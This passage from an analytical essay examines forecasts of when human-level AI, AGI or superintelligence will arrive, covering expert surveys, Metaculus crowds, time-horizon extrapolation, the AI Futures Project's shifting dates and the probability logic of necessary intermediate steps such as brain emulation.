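Between the first survey and the last, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. People who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would already have made it. Repeated moves in the same direction suggest that researchers have been reacting too slowly. But most of the change came in one step after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and ChatGPT may simply have surprised them.

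### How the wording changes the date

The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The two dates should therefore be close together, but in the 2023 survey they were 69 years apart.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. They randomly assigned people to one question or the other, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The occupation question came after several others about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate may well give a later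 date for automating all jobs.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. The researchers gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Asking about the chance "in 10 years" and "in 50 years" may lead people to spread their probability over the whole period. Neither form is obviously right, so the published date combines them.

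Framing effects can be much larger for unfamiliar questions. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but a gap of 69 years suggests that they don't have a settled date in mind.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that journalists report the earlier HLMI date far more often than the later one for occupations. It proposes combining the two sets of answers into a single estimate. That would make the results harder to quote selectively, though an average of two inconsistent answers is not necessarily closer to the truth.

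The 2023 survey also gave an indirect forecast. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. If ten years had covered a third of the distance, for example, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the direct answers about HLMI, but it assumes a constant speed, and most respondents thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their careers.

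### Who answers

Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part, and only about 10% did in 2024. If half of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI by a certain year, they would make up 7.5% of everyone invited, and the views of the other 85% would be unknown. The share of all invitees who expected HLMI by that year could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

It is unlikely to be near either end. Grace and colleagues paid people to take part, told them little about the topic in advance, and found that most groups they compared responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so the survey doesn't seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts or alarmists.

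The list of people invited has a more serious gap. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds names. These researchers see new models first, but they may also be more optimistic because they chose to work there, so including more of them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

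A smaller, more recent survey had very different results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By this definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

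That adds up to 66% who expect AGI within five years or think it is here, yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% hold both views. Some presumably expect the breakthrough soon, and others may not have noticed the tension. The survey is too small to count for much against the AI Impacts series. But it took place almost two years after the most recent of those surveys, and "a wide range of intellectual tasks" is a far lower bar than every task, including physical ones.

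### Crowds of forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets anyone predict an event and combines the predictions. It scores each person once the outcome is known. One simple scoring rule gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the probability someone gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Forecasters therefore do best by giving the probability they believe, and they can learn from their mistakes.

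This works well for questions that close within a year or so. A question about AGI may not close for decades, and forecasters have no score to learn from until it does. The question also needs a definite test that a moderator can check. Metaculus has two main questions, and its list of AGI questions from late July 2026 gives these dates.

| Question | Conditions that a single system must meet | Date |
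|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize; score 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to; do as well as the top quarter of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test; explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound; assemble a complicated model car from its instructions; score 90% on average across a broad set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems | October 2032 |

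Language models can now easily meet several of these conditions individually. The weaker question may remain open partly because a single system has to meet them all and somebody has to run the tests, including a version of a chatbot contest that no longer takes place. The harder question requires a robot, so a system that could do every office job but had no hands would fail. A system with no lasting memory might still pass. The forecast dates for these two questions are therefore not forecasts of when strong AI will arrive.

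Sarma and colleagues note that any question precise enough to resolve has to leave out part of what people mean by AGI. Narrower targets are easier to reach, so crowds will tend to give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. This may partly explain the difference between 2032 and 2042.

The crowd's median forecast for the general system was about 2070 in 2020, 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, then moved back to about 2033 in early 2026. These changes show that a crowd reacts to news faster than a survey that takes 21 months to publish, but the speed is useful only if the crowd changes its forecast by about the right amount.

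The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

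The words "assuming that this happens" make the 50% chance by 2050 conditional. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century at all gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40%, so the unconditional date with even odds would be later than 2050. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

Some of the panel's other questions are also easy to misread. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that one of them asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality in 2030. The answers forecast each scenario's share of the votes rather than the probability that it will happen. Someone certain that the slow scenario would win with 60% of the votes, for example, would answer 60%. The critic also complained that the institute had left out "best match" when it reported the results,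 and the institute agreed to correct this.

### Turning a trend into a date

A trend forecast replaces opinion with measurement, at least in part. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. A forecaster needs to know the present horizon, how long it takes to double, and what horizon would amount to the milestone. Then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

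Suppose that the best model in February 2026 had an 80% horizon of one hour, and that an AI able to replace a company's programmers would need a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to double 11 times, which at four months per doubling would take 44 months, until October 2029. The table shows how the wait depends on the two least certain numbers.

| Doubling time | Requirement: one working year | Requirement: three working years |
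|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 44 months | 50 months |
| 5.5 months | 60 months | 69 months |
| 7 months | 77 months | 88 months |

A mistake in the doubling time affects every doubling, while tripling the required horizon adds only about one and a half doublings. The present horizon is also uncertain. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom, a difference of nearly four doublings, or 15 months at the fastest rate in the table.

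The formula assumes the doubling time stays the same. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, 11 doublings would take 27 months instead of 44. Infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then. That could make sense if a system could eventually handle tasks of any length. But a few years of data can't reliably distinguish a steady trend from one that is slowly speeding up, and the two soon give very different dates.

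*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* shows that the method can cover more than software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI systems' answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates on most text-based tasks to reach between 88% and 97% by 2030.

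This forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the success rates of 60% in 2024 and 70% in 2025 would exceed 100% before 2030, which no success rate can do. If the odds of success grow by a constant factor instead, they rise from 1.5 to 1 in 2024 to 2.3 to 1 in 2025 and about 10 to 1 by early 2030, a success rate of 91%. Even a system at the top of the forecast range would not be strong AI, because the tasks involve only text and "success" means work of minimally sufficient quality.

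### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research in 2027. In late December the group moved its forecast later. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. His forecast was now "around 2030", and the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034.

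By April 2026 the forecast was moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models had continued the fast trend of recent years. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

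In the simple calculation above, these two changes shorten the wait from 69 months to 44, and the faster doubling accounts for most of the difference. The change in the requirement was more subjective, since no measurement had shown that one year was enough. In effect, Kokotajlo saw a good model and concluded that the goal was closer than he had thought.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they measure how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles. To take invented numbers, if the uplift were 1.5 now and an automated coder corresponded to 5, the excess would have to grow from 0.5 to 4, which is three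 doublings. Coding uplift is closer than time horizon to what they want to forecast, but the method needs accurate productivity figures, which companies rarely publish.

In November 2026 the group again moved its forecast earlier, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if this is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member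 of the group, had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

A change of more than a year is a lot to base on one estimate, especially when METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He suspects some people are overreacting and others are belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

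The group's forecasts went from 2027 to about 2030 and back to 2027 in 19 months, though the exact milestone also changed. The shifts could reflect honest updating, but they also show how much such a forecast depends on the latest evidence. When growth is exponential, a small change in the estimated rate can move the date by years.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

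This is a good reason to distrust a confident expert, but it is weaker evidence about whether forecasts are generally too early. Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. A list of failed forecasts will therefore make forecasters look too optimistic, even if as many of them are too pessimistic.

It is also unclear whether people still tend to predict that AI is about 20 years away. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The wait was between 15 and 25 years in the last two surveys, but it was shrinking much faster than time passed.

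Sarma and colleagues make the more basic criticism that nobody can yet check whether forecasts of AGI's arrival are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and checking that takes many resolved forecasts. AGI will arrive at most once, and it has not arrived by any widely accepted test. People who predict next year's test scores well may be poor at predicting something so distant and vague. AI researchers understand the technology but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and nobody has evidence for how much weight to give each group.

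AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site doesn't name its authors, and it picks the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed.

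Scoring forecasts as hits or misses also leaves out how far off they were. Anthropic reports that Claude now writes most of the company's own code, so Amodei's prediction looks too early by perhaps a year or two, at least for companies like his. Simon's is already off by more than forty years. Another of Amodei's predictions can soon be checked. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as predicting that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".

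More cautious forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. The institute has since concluded that its median expert still substantially underestimates progress, at least on standard tests.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project also compared the measurable predictions in its scenario with what had happened in 2025, and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, mainly because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. This comparison is a much more informative test than waiting to see whether AGI arrives in 2027, because it can show how far off a forecast is while there is still time to correct it. However, predicting test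 scores accurately doesn't establish what score strong AI requires.

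## What a necessary intermediate step implies for a date

If strong AI can't exist without some earlier step, a forecast for that step limits the forecast for strong AI. Call the step M and the goal S. Every possible future that contains S by 2035 must also contain M by 2035, so S can't be the more likely of the two. For any year y,

P(S by y) ≤ P(M by y)

The same limit applies to medians. If the chance of M doesn't reach 50% until 2040, the chance of S can't reach 50% any earlier.

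This gives only a ceiling, because M could arrive tomorrow and S a century later or never. A forecaster who wants an actual date also needs the delay between them:

date of S = date of M + delay

If human-level neural networks are a necessary step towards strong AI, strong AI can arrive at the same time as them or later, but not earlier. The evidence discussed earlier is consistent with a delay of anywhere from months to decades between human level and superintelligence.

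### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. M arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2038, or later or never. S follows two or eight years after M, with equal probability.

| M arrives | Chance | S after a short delay | S after a long delay | Chance of this M and S by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 2030 | 2036 | 15% |
| 2032 | 30% | 2034 | 2040 | 15% |
| 2038 | 20% | 2040 | 2046 | 0% |
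| Later or never | 20% | After 2040 or never | After 2046 or never | 0% |

M has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, but S has only a 30% chance, because in half the cases where M arrives by then, the delay is long enough that S arrives after 2035. S has a 45% chance of arriving by 2037 and doesn't pass 50% until 2040, so adding the average delay of five years to M's median date of 2032 gives a median for S that is too early.

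The forecast should change as time passes. If M arrives in 2028, the chance of S by 2035 rises to 50%. If 2032 ends without M, it falls to zero, since the next possible date for M is 2038.

If M isn't necessary, and an independent second route has a 10% chance of reaching S by 2035, the chance of S by then rises from 30% to 37%, because the chance that both routes fail is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. (Adding 10% to 30% would count twice the cases where both succeed.) If 2032 ends without M, the second route still leaves a 10% chance of S by 2035, so a small doubt about whether a step is necessary matters most when the step is late.

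The calculation so far assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when M arrives, but it probably would. Fast growth in computing power or unexpectedly good methods could make M arrive early and then shorten the delay too. Suppose the chance of a short delay is 80% if M arrives in 2028, 40% if it arrives in 2032 and 20% if it arrives in 2038. The delay is still short in half of the cases in which M arrives by 2038, but the chance of S by 2035 on the first route rises from 30% to 36% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4).

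The link could also run the other way, since much more hardware might be available if M comes late. If the chances of the short delay are 20%, 60% and 80%, the chance of S by 2035 falls to 24%. Someone who forecasts M and the delay separately would miss this difference, because neither forecast has changed.

### Forecasts of brain emulation

The copying version of the claim is the easiest to test with this rule, because people have forecast brain emulation and AGI separately. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The crowd gave emulation a 25% chance of happening by January 2042 and a 75% chance by 2207. These dates are quartiles, as are the ends of the range for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

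An older Metaculus question, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, directly concerns the order. It resolves as Yes if someone creates a viable emulated human ("functioning, lasting, sane, etc.") before any other form of human-level digital intelligence exists. The emulation must directly simulate the connectome, in as much physical detail as that requires. Other human-level digital intelligence means a digital entity that can equal or surpass people in most or all core cognitive abilities. If neither exists before 1 January 2060, the question resolves as Ambiguous. The question, whose fuller title is *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016), had a forecast of 1% in October 2025.

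The table sets these beside the AGI forecasts that Metaculus listed a year later.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will someone first emulate a full human brain? | November 2073 (January 2042 to 2207) | 173 | 16 October 2025 |
| Will emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | 1% | 434 | 16 October 2025 |
| Will mind uploading happen before AGI? | 0.5% | 92 | 26 October 2026 |
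| Will it have happened five years after AGI? | 4.5% | 85 | 26 October 2026 |
| When will the first general AI system arrive? | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | about 1,900 | 26 October 2026 |

If emulation were necessary, the chance of general AI by October 2036 couldn't be higher than the chance of emulation by then, which is at most 25%. The crowd puts the chance of general AI by that date at 75%. Anyone who held both forecasts would have to give at least a 50% chance to general AI arriving by then without emulation, and so reject the claim that emulation is necessary.

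The emulation forecast is a year older than the AGI forecast, but that can't explain much of the conflict between them. They would be consistent only if the chance of emulation by 2036 had at least tripled in that year, and the 0.5% chance given to uploading before AGI suggests that it didn't.

The choice of whose forecasts to combine matters more. The latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, which also conflicts with a 25% chance of emulation by the start of that year. But the LEAP panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and Metaculus's chance of emulation by then is between 25% and 50%, so those two could be consistent with the copying version. Max Schons, in his essay for Asimov Press, thinks a human emulation could come by the late 2040s. His date doesn't conflict with the LEAP panel's either, but it still conflicts with Metaculus's date for general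 AI.

The direct question avoids this problem because each forecaster has to compare the two technologies. Someone who thinks the copying version has a 20% chance of being true should give at least a 20% chance that emulation comes first, since emulation must come first if that version is true. A forecaster who answers 1% should therefore give the copying version no more than about a 1% chance.

The 2060 deadline makes that limit slightly too low. If emulation had to come first, there might be only a 40% chance of either technology by 2060, judging by the crowd's emulation dates, so the question would resolve as Ambiguous in many futures where the copying version is true. Allowing for this raises the limit to about 2%.

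These are small, self-selected crowds, and probably few of the forecasters know much about neuroscience. A 25% chance of emulation by 2042 also looks high given the forecasts of AGI around 2030 and only a 4.5% chance of uploading within five years of it. If it is too high, the conflict with the copying version is even stronger.

Some specialists give similar odds. Eth had once hoped that emulation would come first, but in a comment on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* he wrote that he had become a lot more pessimistic about it, and put the chance at about 3%. But according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Hanson still expected in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI.

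The forecasts fit better with emulation depending on AGI than with AGI depending on emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that AGI would remove some of the obstacles to emulation. If emulation needs AGI in practice, it can't be more likely than AGI by any given year, and Metaculus's forecasts easily satisfy that condition. The date of 2073 may then depend partly on when people expect AGI. If it does, using it to predict AGI would be circular.

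This shows that very few of the people who have forecast the order of the two technologies can consistently believe the copying version. It doesn't refute that version, because forecasts are only opinions.

### Unnecessary steps and double counting

If a step could come late, a forecast that wrongly treats it as necessary will be too late. Someone who accepted both the copying version and Metaculus's emulation date would have to put the median for strong AI in 2073 or later, more than forty years after Metaculus's date for general AI. A government that relied on this forecast might reasonably decide to leave the problem to the next generation.

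Another mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent. In the invented example, M has a 60% chance by 2035 and S has a 30% chance. Multiplying them gives 18%, but the chance that both happen is 30%, because S can't happen without M. The 30% already allows for the possibility that M fails to arrive. The correct calculation multiplies the 60% chance of M by the 50% chance of S *given* that M has arrived. For a longer chain,

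P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall (0.5⁶). When Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the remaining two should rise.

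Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". He adds that people often ignore alternative routes and are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. In a chain of ten steps, giving each step a 90% chance instead of 99% lowers the overall chance from about 90% to 35%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

He also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at each earlier step, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke events into stages all the time.

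Kaufman's defence is sound in principle, since the formula is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. To estimate the chance of strong AI given a working brain emulation, for example, a forecaster has to imagine a world with far more advanced neuroscience, where AI research would probably also look very different.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing alternative routes can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten depend on the same advance in computer hardware, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be much lower. The 37% in the invented example also assumes that the two routes are independent.

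One way to handle shared causes is to simulate many possible futures, as Sandberg (2014) did for brain emulation in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. If hardware improves rapidly in one simulated future, every step that needs hardware can come earlier in that future. The result still depends on the list of steps, so including an unnecessary step will tend to make the dates too late.

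### Why the performance version is harder to test

If M and S are the same event, the delay between them is zero and their probabilities are equal, so the rule can't be used to test anything. This is the case in the performance version when strong AI means human-level ability.

The remaining claim is that only a neural network can reach human level. Barnett's Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* asks about networks with many layers. In about October 2024, the median answer from 267 forecasters was 95%, and the average was 85%. These forecasts strongly support the view that networks will come first, but not that they are necessary. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to an AGI without deep learning can be at most 95% sure that deep learning is necessary.

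If strong AI means superintelligence, M and S are different events, but the available forecasts don't separate them properly. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between "weakly general AI" and superintelligence, and the median of 357 forecasts in October 2026 was 28.1 months. The question assumes that weakly general AI comes first, so the forecasts can't be used to test whether it must. An AI could also pass the tests for weakly general AI without matching people across all cognitive tasks.

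The crowd's date for weakly general AI was September 2027, and adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the crowd's date for the first general AI system. Adding medians is unreliable, as the invented example showed, and different people answered the questions. But superintelligence could come first, because the general AI question requires a robot, which a superintelligence might not have.

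A proper test would be to ask the same people when one network will match humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks, when superintelligence will arrive, and which will come first. They would also need to agree on what counts as matching humans. Two forecasters could predict the same scores for every future system and still disagree about whether a system that excels at mathematics but can't remember what happened last week has reached human level.
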